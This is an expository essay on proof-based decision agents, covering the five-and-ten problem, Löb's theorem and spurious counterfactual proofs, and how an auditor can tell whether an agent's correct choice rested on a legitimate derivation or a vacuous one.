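# Auditing whether a formal agent's correct decision rested on a legitimate reason

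## Agents that decide by proof, and what auditing their reasons means

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses an action by proving theorems about the consequences of each option. Decision theorists use such agents as a fully specified model of rational choice. The agent has its own source code and that of its environment. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes action a, the utility is u", and takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. Auditing the agent's reasons means finding out whether a correct action came from a real comparison of the options or from a valid proof that carries no information about one of them. Both can lead to the same action and payoff.

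The model comes from work on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In UDT, an agent picks the course of action that scores best, assuming its algorithm always follows it. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote a version of this idea in a few lines of code. In that version, the universe is a program U that returns a utility, and the agent is a subprogram A inside U that can read the source code of both.

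The simplest universe program of this kind offers a $5 bill and a $10 bill to an agent that cares only about money:

```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5,  return 5
```

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this "five-and-ten problem" to introduce the whole subject. The agent's designer wants it to prove two conditionals:

A() = 5 → U() = 5
A() = 10 → U() = 10

Both follow from the text of U alone. If A returns 5, the second line of U applies and U returns 5. The same reasoning shows that if A returns 10, U returns 10. Once the agent has proved one utility for each action, it compares them and takes the $10 because 10 is more than 5.

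The agent could try each action in U and read off the result without searching for proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that evaluating policies directly would give the right values in a universe like this one. Proofs become useful when the universe contains other copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its twin's cooperation as an independent event with probability p expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. A proof-based agent can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, because its twin runs the same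 code. It therefore cooperates, without needing to be told where in the universe its copy is.

### What the arrow means

The arrow in these formulas is the material conditional. "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it is true only because its "if" part is false.

If the agent takes the $10, then "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is true, but so are "A() = 5 → U() = 0" and "A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000", because A does not return 5. The designer meant something stronger, roughly "if the agent were to take the $5, it would get 5", which the formula does not capture. As Benson-Tilsen points out, a vacuous conditional is not true because of any relationship between the universe and agents that take the action. Most of the difficulty in auditing these agents comes from this gap between the formula and what the designer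 meant.

### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

The agent needs a formal system to prove things in, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of mathematical induction. That is enough to express claims about programs, because one can code programs, formulas and proofs as numbers. A sentence about numbers can therefore also be about what a program returns, or about PA itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes "PA proves P" as a formula stating that some number codes a correct proof of P from PA's axioms. Logicians abbreviate this formula as □P.

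A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, because anything follows from a contradiction. A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. An exercise in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers an example. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory that is also consistent, even though the new axiom is false. The analyses of proof-based agents assume that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the agent takes the $10, the agent takes the $10.

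People assume PA's soundness from outside the theory, and PA cannot establish it itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with a checkable list of axioms and at least the strength of PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that for any sentence P, PA proves "□P → P" (if P is provable in PA, then P is true) only when PA also proves P. So one way to establish that PA proves P is to show within PA that if P is provable, it is true.

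The reason resembles a well-known paradox, which the textbook illustrates with Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then what S states holds, its "if" part is satisfied, and Santa Claus exists. So the truth of S leads to Santa Claus, which is exactly what S states, so S is true, so Santa Claus exists. PA has no formula for "true", which blocks the paradox, but it does have one for "provable". Suppose, then, that PA proves □P → P, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The argument runs inside PA:

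1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too.
2. A machine can check proofs, and PA can reproduce the check. So "S is provable" is itself provable.
3. Putting these together, P is provable, and by the assumption □P → P, P holds.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S is provable, then P. That is what S states, so PA has now proved S.
5. Since PA has proved S, it also proves that S is provable, and P follows.

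Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1.

A proof-based agent acts on what it proves, so a proof about its action can help to make its own conclusion true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presented Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, says that many of the institute's papers cite Löb because of this kind of self-reference, in which an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. This self-reference can be harmless. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses DupocBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When DupocBot meets its own copy,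 each search succeeds only if the other does, and it is not obvious that either will. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both searches succeed once the limit is large enough, so both copies cooperate.

### Provability oracles

A search for a proof that does not exist never ends. The simplest models avoid this problem by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program eventually stops. The agent learns whether PA proves P by asking the oracle whether a program that lists all of PA's proofs and stops at the first proof of P would ever stop. This makes the device a provability oracle, which no computer could implement.

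Slepnev used an oracle to avoid an arbitrary constant in an earlier model, which searched for proofs up to a fixed length that nothing in the universe program determined. Soares and Fallenstein call the oracle forgivable because their algorithm is meant to define choosing the best action, and a definition does not have to run. For Benson-Tilsen, the oracle simplifies the analysis because the agent finds any proof that exists, so nobody has to keep track of how long it searches.

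Agents that rely on a proof oracle are some distance from anything one could build, though perhaps less than it seems. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a form of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and time. The 2026 paper on DupocBot weakens one of the assumptions behind that line of work. It requires only that the resources PA-style systems need to verify a proof internally be polynomial in the proof's length, where earlier versions assumed they were linear. Self-fulfilling proofs therefore don't depend on the oracle.

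### Reasoning about actions the agent will not take

An agent comparing two actions must evaluate both, though it will take only one. If the agent is a deterministic program that can read its own code, taking the rejected action is logically impossible. If such a program A returns 10, then "A() = 5" is as logically false as "7 is an even number", because of what the code computes. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that decision theory for such agents needs counterpossibles. Some of these seem sensible. For example, one can describe how internet cryptography would collapse if P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and the description would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP. Formal logic doesn't support that impression, because a falsehood implies every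 statement.

The impossibility can be provable as well as true. A completed run of an agent without an oracle is a finite calculation, and PA can verify any finite calculation. So PA proves that A returns 10, hence that A does not return 5, hence "A() = 5 → U() = u" for every u. The most direct proof retraces the agent's entire search, so it is longer than any proof the search covers and the agent will not find it. Löb's theorem can provide shorter proofs, and one of these, though valid, can lead the agent to take the wrong bill.

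Using probabilities does not remove the problem. An agent that is certain it will not take the $5 has to divide zero by zero to calculate its expected utility conditional on taking it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a common fix, leaving the agent a little doubt about something such as its hardware, makes the calculation possible but does not make the answer reasonable. They imagine an agent that nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would do so only when broken. If it turns left because of that expectation, its reasoning has gone wrong.

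### Fair problems

A decision problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the action taken, not on how the agent chose it. The five-and-ten problem is fair in this sense. The entry *fair problem class* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives an example of an unfair problem, in which an agent gets $10 for choosing X over Y if it does so because it prefers whatever comes first alphabetically, and nothing if it chooses X because it wants money. Benson-Tilsen calls the fairness condition "behavioral" and states it formally: for any two agents A and B, if A(U) = B(U), then U(A) = U(B).

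Fairness helps an auditor by giving each action a definite value. The auditor can learn what taking the $5 bill is worth by replacing the agent with a program that always returns 5 and running U. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this is easy only from the outside, where someone has already divided the world into an agent and a universe with a hole for the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, the auditor would have to find and replace both copies, and a copy written in another programming language could be hard to recognise.

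Fairness makes the audit harder in one respect. A fair problem gives a decision the same score whether the agent's reason for it was good or bad, so an auditor cannot use the score to tell which it was.

### The audit question

Two agents in the five-and-ten universe can both take the $10 for different reasons. The first proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10" by reading U, and takes the $10. The second also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" by reading U, but it derives "A() = 5 → U() = 0" from a proof of "A() ≠ 5". It then compares 10 with 0 and takes the $10. Neither agent has made a logical error, but the 0 in the second agent's comparison has nothing to do with what the $5 bill is worth. An auditor wants to say that only the first agent acted on a legitimate reason, meaning a derivation that tracks what the available actions would really lead to, although the term has no agreed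 formal definition.

Epistemologists say that a person has propositional justification for a belief when good reasons for it are available to them, and doxastic justification when they hold the belief because of those reasons. A detective who has conclusive fingerprint evidence against a suspect on file, but believes the suspect guilty because of a horoscope, has only propositional justification. In the five-and-ten universe, sound proofs of both correct conditionals exist in PA whatever the agent does, so a good reason for taking the $10 is always available. According to Benson-Tilsen, the danger is that the agent misses those proofs and finds others. To assess doxastic justification, the audit must therefore determine which derivation the agent acted on.

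What an auditor can learn about an agent's reasons depends on what they can inspect. An auditor who can observe only behaviour can place the agent in a universe and record its action. The agent is deterministic, so repeating the run adds nothing, and any further evidence must come from other universes. A program whose entire code is "return 10" would pass the five-and-ten test. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that good results under test conditions never justify high confidence on their own. They cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. It produced a makeshift radio instead, whose output looked right because it used circuit tracks on the motherboard to pick up and amplify oscillating signals from nearby computers.

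An auditor who has the source code can work out what an action implies about what the agent proved. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a fixed time looking for a proof that $5 pays more than $10, returns 5 if it finds one, and otherwise returns 10. When this agent takes the $10, it may have run out of time without proving anything about either bill, and nobody could learn that from watching it. Source code also allows general results. Benson-Tilsen, for example, proves that the choice of one oracle-using agent depends only on the true payoffs and on which utility the agent checks first for each action. But the code does not list the proofs that a particular search will find. If the search has a length limit, the auditor can rerun it and record the proofs, however much computation that takes. The auditor can't do this for an agent that uses an oracle, because there is no search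 to rerun.

The fullest evidence an auditor can have is a log of every derivation the agent found, in order, with the ones it acted on marked. Only an agent that searches for proofs can produce such a log. An oracle returns only yes or no, without a derivation. If PA proves that the agent will not take the $5, even the correct conditional "A() = 5 → U() = 5" has a vacuous proof as well as one that uses the definition of U. There is then no fact about which proof an oracle-using agent relied on, unless someone adds a rule for picking one. A complete log shows which proof the agent used, but the auditor must still judge whether each derivation is legitimate. Slepnev distinguished "silly" from "serious" counterfactuals but could not say exactly where the line between them lies.

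## How a valid proof can lead an agent to the wrong action

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes the earliest version of Slepnev's agent, a program that searches for proofs up to a fixed length and takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. Most of the conditionals it proves have false "if" parts, because it takes only one action. Slepnev argued that the agent would still choose well, because it makes the "if" part of the winning conditional true by acting on it, so that conditional must be correct. For example, if PA proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and the agent takes action 1 for that reason, it gets 1,000,000.

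This guarantee covers only the action the agent takes, not what the other actions would have yielded. A commenter under the post noted this and gave an example that uses probabilities in place of proofs. A universe pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent relies on a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements, and the function assigns 99% to both "action 1 yields 1" and "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have paid. Yet both statements are true, the first vacuously, because the agent never takes action 1.

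Slepnev, who posts on the discussion site LessWrong as cousin_it, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that valid proofs could cause the same trouble. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these models with Slepnev, and a user called orthonormal asked for a formal example, which Slepnev gave in March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Nesov had already proposed a fix, the chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take.

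### The five-and-ten argument, line by line

LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the problem. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it concludes that $5 must be more than $10 and that it should therefore take the $5. Löb's theorem turns a very similar argument into a valid proof.

Benson-Tilsen gives the formal version for the universe where taking the $5 bill yields 5 and taking the $10 bill yields 10. As before, □P means that PA proves P. The asterisks mark two steps that need an extra assumption about the agent.

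1. PA proves A() = 5 → U() = 5, by reading the text of U.
2. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □(A() = 5 → U() = 5).
3. \* PA proves that the agent finds the proof from line 1, and so values the $5 bill at 5.
4. Now suppose □(A() = 5): PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
5. Then □(A() ≠ 10), because the agent returns only one value.
6. Then □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), because the "if" part is provably false.
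7. \* Then the agent finds the proof from line 6, and so values the $10 bill at 0.
8. Then the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, so A() = 5.
9. PA can carry out lines 4 to 8 itself, so it proves □(A() = 5) → A() = 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5.

Up to line 8, the proof only supposes that the agent takes the $5. Löb's theorem then establishes the conclusion without that supposition. Since PA is sound, the agent really does take the $5.

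The conditional in line 6 is vacuously true, so the argument contains no false statement. The agent goes wrong because it uses the 0 to compare the bills.

The wiki entry also describes an agent that makes the opposite mistake. It proves that it will never take the $5, infers that taking the $5 would yield enormous utility, and takes the $5. A sound proof system rules this out, because the agent would have proved something false. A spurious proof can therefore only be about an action the agent rejects, and it does harm by making a better action look worse than it is.

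Demski and Garrabrant call this error stable, meaning that the agent cannot escape it by learning or by reasoning for longer. The agent expects 5 from the $5 bill and gets 5. It never takes the $10, so it never sees evidence against its conclusion that doing so would yield 0. Uncertainty about its situation does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the agent is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem, the usual argument can still work within that 95%.

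### What the agent has to know about its own search

Both marked steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it and use it". In line 7, the second does not follow from the first alone, because the agent could find "A() = 10 → U() = 10" before it finds "A() = 10 → U() = 0", and then it would value the $10 bill correctly. Proving line 7 in PA therefore requires information about the order in which the agent searches.

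Suppose the agent has a provability oracle and asks it about one possible utility at a time, keeping the first for which the answer is yes. It starts with 5 for the $5 bill and with 0 for the $10 bill. Line 3 now holds, because PA proves that taking the $5 yields 5, and 5 is the first utility the agent asks about. Line 7 also holds, because if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the oracle answers yes to the agent's first question about the $10 bill, and the agent records 0. PA can prove all of this from the agent's code, so the proof succeeds and the agent takes the $5.

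The same argument fails with the bills swapped, so it does not prove that the agent takes the $10. Suppose PA proves A() = 10. Then PA also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 0", but the agent never checks for this proof, because it has already recorded 5 for the $5 bill. It would still take the $10 if it recorded 10 for the $10 bill. However, it first checks whether PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0", so PA would have to prove that PA does not prove this sentence. Only a consistent theory leaves any sentence unproved, so PA would be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.

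Benson-Tilsen gives a more general reason why the marked steps cannot always be available. If they were, PA would prove both A() = 5 and A() = 10, which is a contradiction.

The search order can also protect an agent. *A different angle on UDT* describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and checks whether some strategy provably leads to each one. This agent never finds a harmful spurious proof. If PA proved that the agent would not adopt some strategy, PA would also prove that this strategy leads to the best outcome, and the agent would find that proof first and adopt the strategy.

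Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $10 unless a timed search finds a proof that the $5 pays more. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, though someone reading the code would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". If P is provable, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5. That makes P true, because the $5 does pay 5 and the half about the $10 is vacuous when the agent doesn't take it. So PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

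*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a discussion on the same site, objects to the step from "P is provable" to "the agent returns 5", because some other proof might come first and cause a different action. The step is safe if the agent looks only for P, it argues, but then the agent has been hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement, and its failure tells us little about agents that try to maximise utility. The objection is only partly right about this example. If the agent keeps searching until it finds a proof that favours the $5, it returns 5 whichever such proof comes first. But the objection is right that the code treats the two bills differently. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default.

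Lopsided agents like this one are plausible, though. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein considers an agent too limited to prove that any action is optimal. Such an agent might have a fallback action and depart from it only if it finds, within a time limit, a proof that another action yields more. Fallenstein calls this agent a "meliorizer". If its fallback is to take the $10, it can prove that taking the $10 yields 1 and take the $5 instead, which makes the statement about the $10 vacuously true because the agent never takes the $10.

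Fallenstein traces the problem to comparing actions, which requires the agent to assign a value to an action it will not take. An agent that needs only to prove "if I take this action, my goal is achieved" before acting is safe, because the "if" part is true of whatever action it takes. In the five-and-ten universe, an agent whose goal is to get at least 7 could not be led to take the $5 in this way, because it would need a proof that taking the $5 yields at least 7, and taking the $5 would make that statement false.

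### A supplier of valid proofs

In Slepnev's 2012 example, the agent gets a proof from another program instead of searching for one itself, and checks it before acting on it. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

If the agent takes a proof P as its input, P has to be about what the agent does when given P. P can't include a full copy of itself, because it also needs further steps and would have to be longer than itself. Slepnev therefore introduces a program Q that generates the proof. The proof can then mention Q, whose code is short however long its output is.

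```
U():   if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
       otherwise, return 10

A(P):  if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
           A(Q()) = a → U() = u   and
           A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u,
       return a
       otherwise, choose by some other method
```

The agent acts on a proof only if the proof gives the payoff of an action and shows that no other action has a higher payoff. A legitimate proof of this kind exists for action 2, with u = 10, and it follows directly from the text of U.

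Let X be the same kind of claim about action 1:

A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5

Q searches through all possible proofs in order and returns the first proof of X it finds. X and Q refer to each other, which is possible because a program can contain a description of its own source code, a technique called quining.

Any action other than 1 yields 10, which makes X look false. But suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which checks it, finds no mistake, and returns 1. The universe yields 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false. So if X is provable, X is true. This reasoning uses only the code of U, A and Q, and the proof system can reproduce it. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable. So Q does find a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

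The claim that any action other than action 1 yields at most 5 is true, because the formula is a material conditional and the agent takes no other action. The proof therefore does not mean that the proof system can prove false statements, a question one reader raised and then withdrew.

Checking that the proof is valid therefore doesn't protect the agent. The conclusion does follow from the axioms, but X is true only because the agent acts on the proof, and the check cannot detect this. The same construction works for any other action if that action and its payoff replace 1 and 5. Slepnev concludes that an agent of this type cannot safely use just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because such arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

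In the discussion under cousin_it's post, Nesov identified two features that make Q dangerous. Q accepts only a spurious proof, ignoring the natural ones, and the agent acts on what Q finds. Together, these features ensure that X is true if it is provable, which is what Löb's theorem requires. An ordinary search would stop at the natural proof about action 2 if it found that first. Q differs from such a search only in what it ignores, and everything it gives the agent is correct.

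As written, Q takes exponential time because it lists every proof in order. Slepnev asked whether one could build the self-referring proof directly, and a user called gRR sketched a possible answer. Q would output three pieces joined together: a proof that if Q's output is a valid proof of X then X is true, a proof that Q's output is a valid proof of X, and X itself.

### How it could happen by accident

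Nobody would knowingly install Q in an agent, but Slepnev argues that a designer could end up with a badly behaved proof search by accident. Suppose that the branch of U that returns 10 must first run a long, complicated calculation, while the payoffs stay the same. A natural proof that action 2 is best now has to show that the calculation finishes and that the branch returns 10, so the proof grows with the length of the calculation.

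The spurious proof for action 1 hardly grows as the calculation in the long branch of U gets longer. It uses the short branch to show that action 1 yields 5, and it derives the claim about every other action from the fact that the agent takes action 1, so it doesn't require computing what the long branch returns. If that calculation is long enough, the spurious proof is much shorter than the other proof. A designer might reasonably save time by having the agent start with actions likely to have short proofs, and the agent may then find the spurious proof and stop.

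Demski and Garrabrant describe the same effect in the five-and-ten problem. They drop the default action and consider an agent that searches for proofs about what each bill yields, shortest first. In the original universe, the agent takes the $10 because the natural proofs are only a few steps long. They then replace the universe with one that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict. The shortest proof now bypasses the complicated part of the universe and is spurious.

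A length limit can cause the same failure. Slepnev's 2010 agent keeps searching for proofs up to that limit, even after it finds one, and takes the action with the highest utility it has found. A spurious proof that undervalues the better action does no harm as long as the natural proof about that action fits within the limit, because the natural proof gives the action a higher utility. But if the calculation makes the natural proof too long, the agent may find only the spurious one.

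The argument from proof lengths is less secure than the construction with Q. Under cousin_it's post, orthonormal asked whether a universe could be written that was certain to fool an agent that goes through proofs by length and acts on the first suitable one. Slepnev did not know. gRR proposed several universes. Slepnev objected that the Löb step fails for one of them, because the agent might find a different proof before it gets to S, so "if S is provable, then S" does not follow from reading the code. Another turned out never to give 10 to any agent, so action 1 really was the best choice and the proof was not spurious. Demski and Garrabrant state their version in an informal survey and do not work through this step. Complete arguments show that an agent can go wrong when it acts on Q's proofs, and when it uses an oracle and the order of its questions is provable in PA. For an ordinary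 search that starts with the shortest proofs, the comparison of lengths makes the failure plausible but does not prove that it happens.

Slepnev changes the universe with the long calculation once more, so that the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 still returns 5, so it is now the right choice, and a natural proof shows this by working through the calculation to the 0. The short spurious proof still exists, and an agent that finds it first takes action 1 and gets the best available outcome. But the agent has not worked out what the long branch returns, and the same short proof would have led it to action 1 if that branch had returned 10.

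## A correct choice that rests on a spurious proof

One can calculate which action an agent with a provability oracle will choose by using a few numbers, without following any search for proofs. Benson-Tilsen proved this in 2014 for agents that know their own search order. One can then list the search orders under which an agent takes the $10, check each one, and find that the agent has often recorded the wrong value for the $5 bill.

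### What the agent stores

Benson-Tilsen's agent works like the oracle-using agent in the five-and-ten argument. For each action, it checks possible utilities in a fixed order, which can differ between actions, and stores the first one for which the oracle answers yes. It then takes the action with the largest stored utility, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action. In the five-and-ten universe, let action 1 be taking the $5 and action 2 taking the $10, so that ties go to the $10.

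The universe must be fair and transparent. In a transparent universe, PA proves the correct conditional for every action, as it does in the five-and-ten universe. Transparency guarantees that the agent finds something to store, because the true utility is on each list and the oracle will answer yes when the agent reaches it.

Benson-Tilsen first proves, in Lemma 4.1, that the agent stores either the true utility of an action or the first utility on that action's list. Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts 0, 3, 5 and the agent stores 3. Then PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 3". By transparency it also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5". The universe returns only one utility, so PA proves that A() ≠ 5. Every conditional about taking the $5 is then vacuous and provable, including "A() = 5 → U() = 0", so the agent would have stopped at 0 and never tested 3.

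PA can carry out this argument too, so it proves that the agent stores one of these two values for each action, though it often cannot prove which.

### How four numbers fix the choice

With two actions, the agent's choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the utility the agent tries first for each. By Theorem 4.5, the agent takes the worse action if that action's true payoff and first-tried utility both beat the better action's first-tried utility. Otherwise it takes the better action. Here "beat" includes winning a tie under the agent's tie rule.

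Benson-Tilsen says that an action meeting this condition "dominates" the other. The theorem states that, for any number of actions, exactly one is "safe", meaning that it dominates every action with a higher payoff and no action with a lower payoff dominates it. The agent takes the safe action. One can find it by going through the actions once and keeping the winner of each comparison.

The proof for the two bills has two halves, and both use Löb's theorem. Suppose first that taking the $5 dominates taking the $10. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent stores the first-tried value for the $10 bill. Both of the values it could store for the $5 bill exceed that value, so it takes the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the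 agent does not take the $10.

Suppose that taking the $5 does not dominate, but the agent takes it anyway. Because PA is sound, the agent must have stored the true value, 5, for the action it took. It cannot have stored 10 for the $10 bill, or it would have taken the $10. So it stored the first-tried value for the $10, and 5 beat that value. Since the $5 does not dominate, its own first-tried value must lose to the value stored for the $10. PA can prove that the agent stores this value for the $10, because the oracle's yes means that a proof exists, and PA can verify any existing proof. PA therefore proves that if the agent provably rejects the $5, then it stores the first-tried value for the $5, that value loses, and the agent rejects the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent rejects the $5. But the agent took the $5, which contradicts PA's soundness.

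### Two search orders

Benson-Tilsen's paper has no numerical search orders. The numbers in the next two cases and the table after them come from applying the theorem to the five-and-ten universe.

In the (5, 0) order, the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. This is the oracle-using agent that the five-and-ten argument defeats, and the theorem gives the same result. The true payoff and the first-tried value of the $5 bill are both 5, which is more than the 0 tried first for the $10 bill, so taking the $5 dominates.

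In the (0, 0) order, the agent tries 0 first for both bills. The true payoff of the $5 bill still beats 0, but the first value tried for it only ties with 0, and ties go to the $10. Taking the $5 therefore doesn't dominate, and the agent takes the $10. An auditor has to go through the derivation to see what the agent has stored.

1. Suppose □(A() ≠ 5): PA proves that the agent does not take the $5.
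2. Then □(A() = 5 → U() = 0), because the "if" part is provably false.
3. The agent tries 0 first for the $5 bill, so it stores 0.
4. By Lemma 4.1, the agent stores either 0 or 10 for the $10 bill.
5. If it stores 10, the $10 bill wins outright. If it stores 0, the bills tie and the tie rule picks the $10. Either way A() = 10, so A() ≠ 5.
6. PA can carry out lines 1 to 5 itself, so it proves □(A() ≠ 5) → A() ≠ 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 5.

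Line 1 was only a supposition, but line 6 shows that it is true. The agent therefore really does store "taking the $5 yields 0", as lines 2 and 3 describe.

Soundness determines the value of the $10 bill, which line 4 left open. PA proves A() ≠ 5, so the agent takes the $10 and the universe returns 10. If PA also proved "A() = 10 → U() = 0", it would have proved a conditional with a true "if" part and a false "then" part, which a sound theory cannot do. So the oracle answers no at 0, and the agent continues down the list until it stores 10. By the same reasoning, the value the agent stores for any action it takes is true.

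The agent therefore compares 0 with 10 and makes the best choice on the strength of a spurious proof.

Line 5 uses the tie rule because the derivation has to cover a tie, even though none ever occurs. Someone who trusts PA can see that the agent stores 10 for the $10 bill, but PA cannot prove this. To do so, it would have to prove that "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is unprovable, and so prove its own consistency.

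If the lists contain only the utilities 0, 5 and 10, there are nine combinations of first-tried values. In each pair below, the value for the $5 bill comes first.

| First-tried values | Stored values | Bill taken | Does PA prove A() ≠ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 10 | $10 | Yes |
| 0, 5 | 0, 10 | $10 | Yes |
| 0, 10 | 0, 10 | $10 | Yes |
| 5, 0 | 5, 0 | $5 | No |
| 5, 5 | 5, 10 | $10 | Yes |
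| 5, 10 | 5, 10 | $10 | Yes |
| 10, 0 | 5, 0 | $5 | No |
| 10, 5 | 5, 10 | $10 | No |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | $10 | Yes |

The agent takes the $10 under seven of the nine search orders. In four of those, it stores a wrong value for the $5 bill. Under (5, 5) and (5, 10), the stored value is right, but PA also proves that the agent rejects the $5, so the conditional has both a natural proof and a vacuous one. As before, there is no fact about which proof an oracle-using agent relied on.

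Only the (10, 5) order leads to the $10 without any vacuous proof about the $5 bill. Under that order, the agent would take the $5 only if PA proved both that it takes the $5 and that it doesn't. Proving that it rejects the $5 would therefore prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. An auditor who knows only that the agent took the $10 can rule out (5, 0) and (10, 0), but cannot tell the (10, 5) agent from the other six.

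### Whether a harmless spurious proof matters

The wrong number under the (0, 0) order arguably doesn't matter, because the agent would still have taken the $10 if it had stored the true 5 in place of the 0. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which someone who knows they are going to take the $10 tries to imagine taking the $5 and makes an absurd prediction, such as "I'd have to be blind!" Demski and Garrabrant think this is all right, because the person still expects the $5 to turn out badly and still takes the $10. Their concern is with absurd predictions about the $10.

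Fallenstein gave a more general argument while discussing a related agent, which Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), had described in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. Slepnev's agent finds and keeps every provable conditional linking one of its actions to an outcome, then takes the action whose conditional has the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen's agent keeps only one conditional per action. Slepnev's post originally stated that spurious conditionals were unprovable for his agent.

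Fallenstein replied with a counterexample. Suppose an agent has two actions, one leading to $5 and the other to $10, that these are the only possible outcomes, and that the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10 action. PA proves that the $10 action leads to the best possible outcome. No other action can do better, and the tie rule favours this one, so PA proves that the agent takes it. PA then also proves that the agent rejects the $5, and therefore proves the vacuous conditional "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10". The agent finds this conditional alongside the correct one, so the two actions tie at $10 and the agent takes the right one by the tie rule.

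Fallenstein called this harmless and proposed a corrected claim that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. If PA proves that the agent rejects some action, it also proves that this action leads to every outcome, including the best one. The agent's collection then contains a pair with the best outcome, so the agent picks such a pair. Because PA is sound, the conditional about the action the agent takes is true, and the agent gets the best outcome. Slepnev accepted the correction, and the post now states only that spurious implications never lead to a suboptimal outcome. The user orthonormal concluded that one need not eliminate every spurious counterfactual, "only the malignant ones".

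Benson-Tilsen's agents show how much this argument depends on the agent's design. Slepnev's agent keeps every provable pair and chooses the best, which has the same effect as trying the highest utility first for each action, so it behaves like the (10, 10) agent in the table. Fallenstein's claim fails for the (5, 0) agent, which finds a spurious conditional and gets only 5. That agent stores 0 for the $10 bill and never checks whether taking the $10 also provably yields 10.

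The (0, 0) agent satisfies the claim because it gets the best outcome, but Fallenstein's reasoning does not explain why it does. In Slepnev's agent, a spurious conditional guarantees that the best outcome is available. The (0, 0) agent's spurious conditional does not, and reversing the tie rule shows the difference. When ties go to the $5, Slepnev's agent still takes the $10. It would take the $5 only if PA proved that it rejects the $5, and a sound theory cannot prove this if the proof would make the agent take the $5. So there is no such proof, and the spurious conditional disappears.

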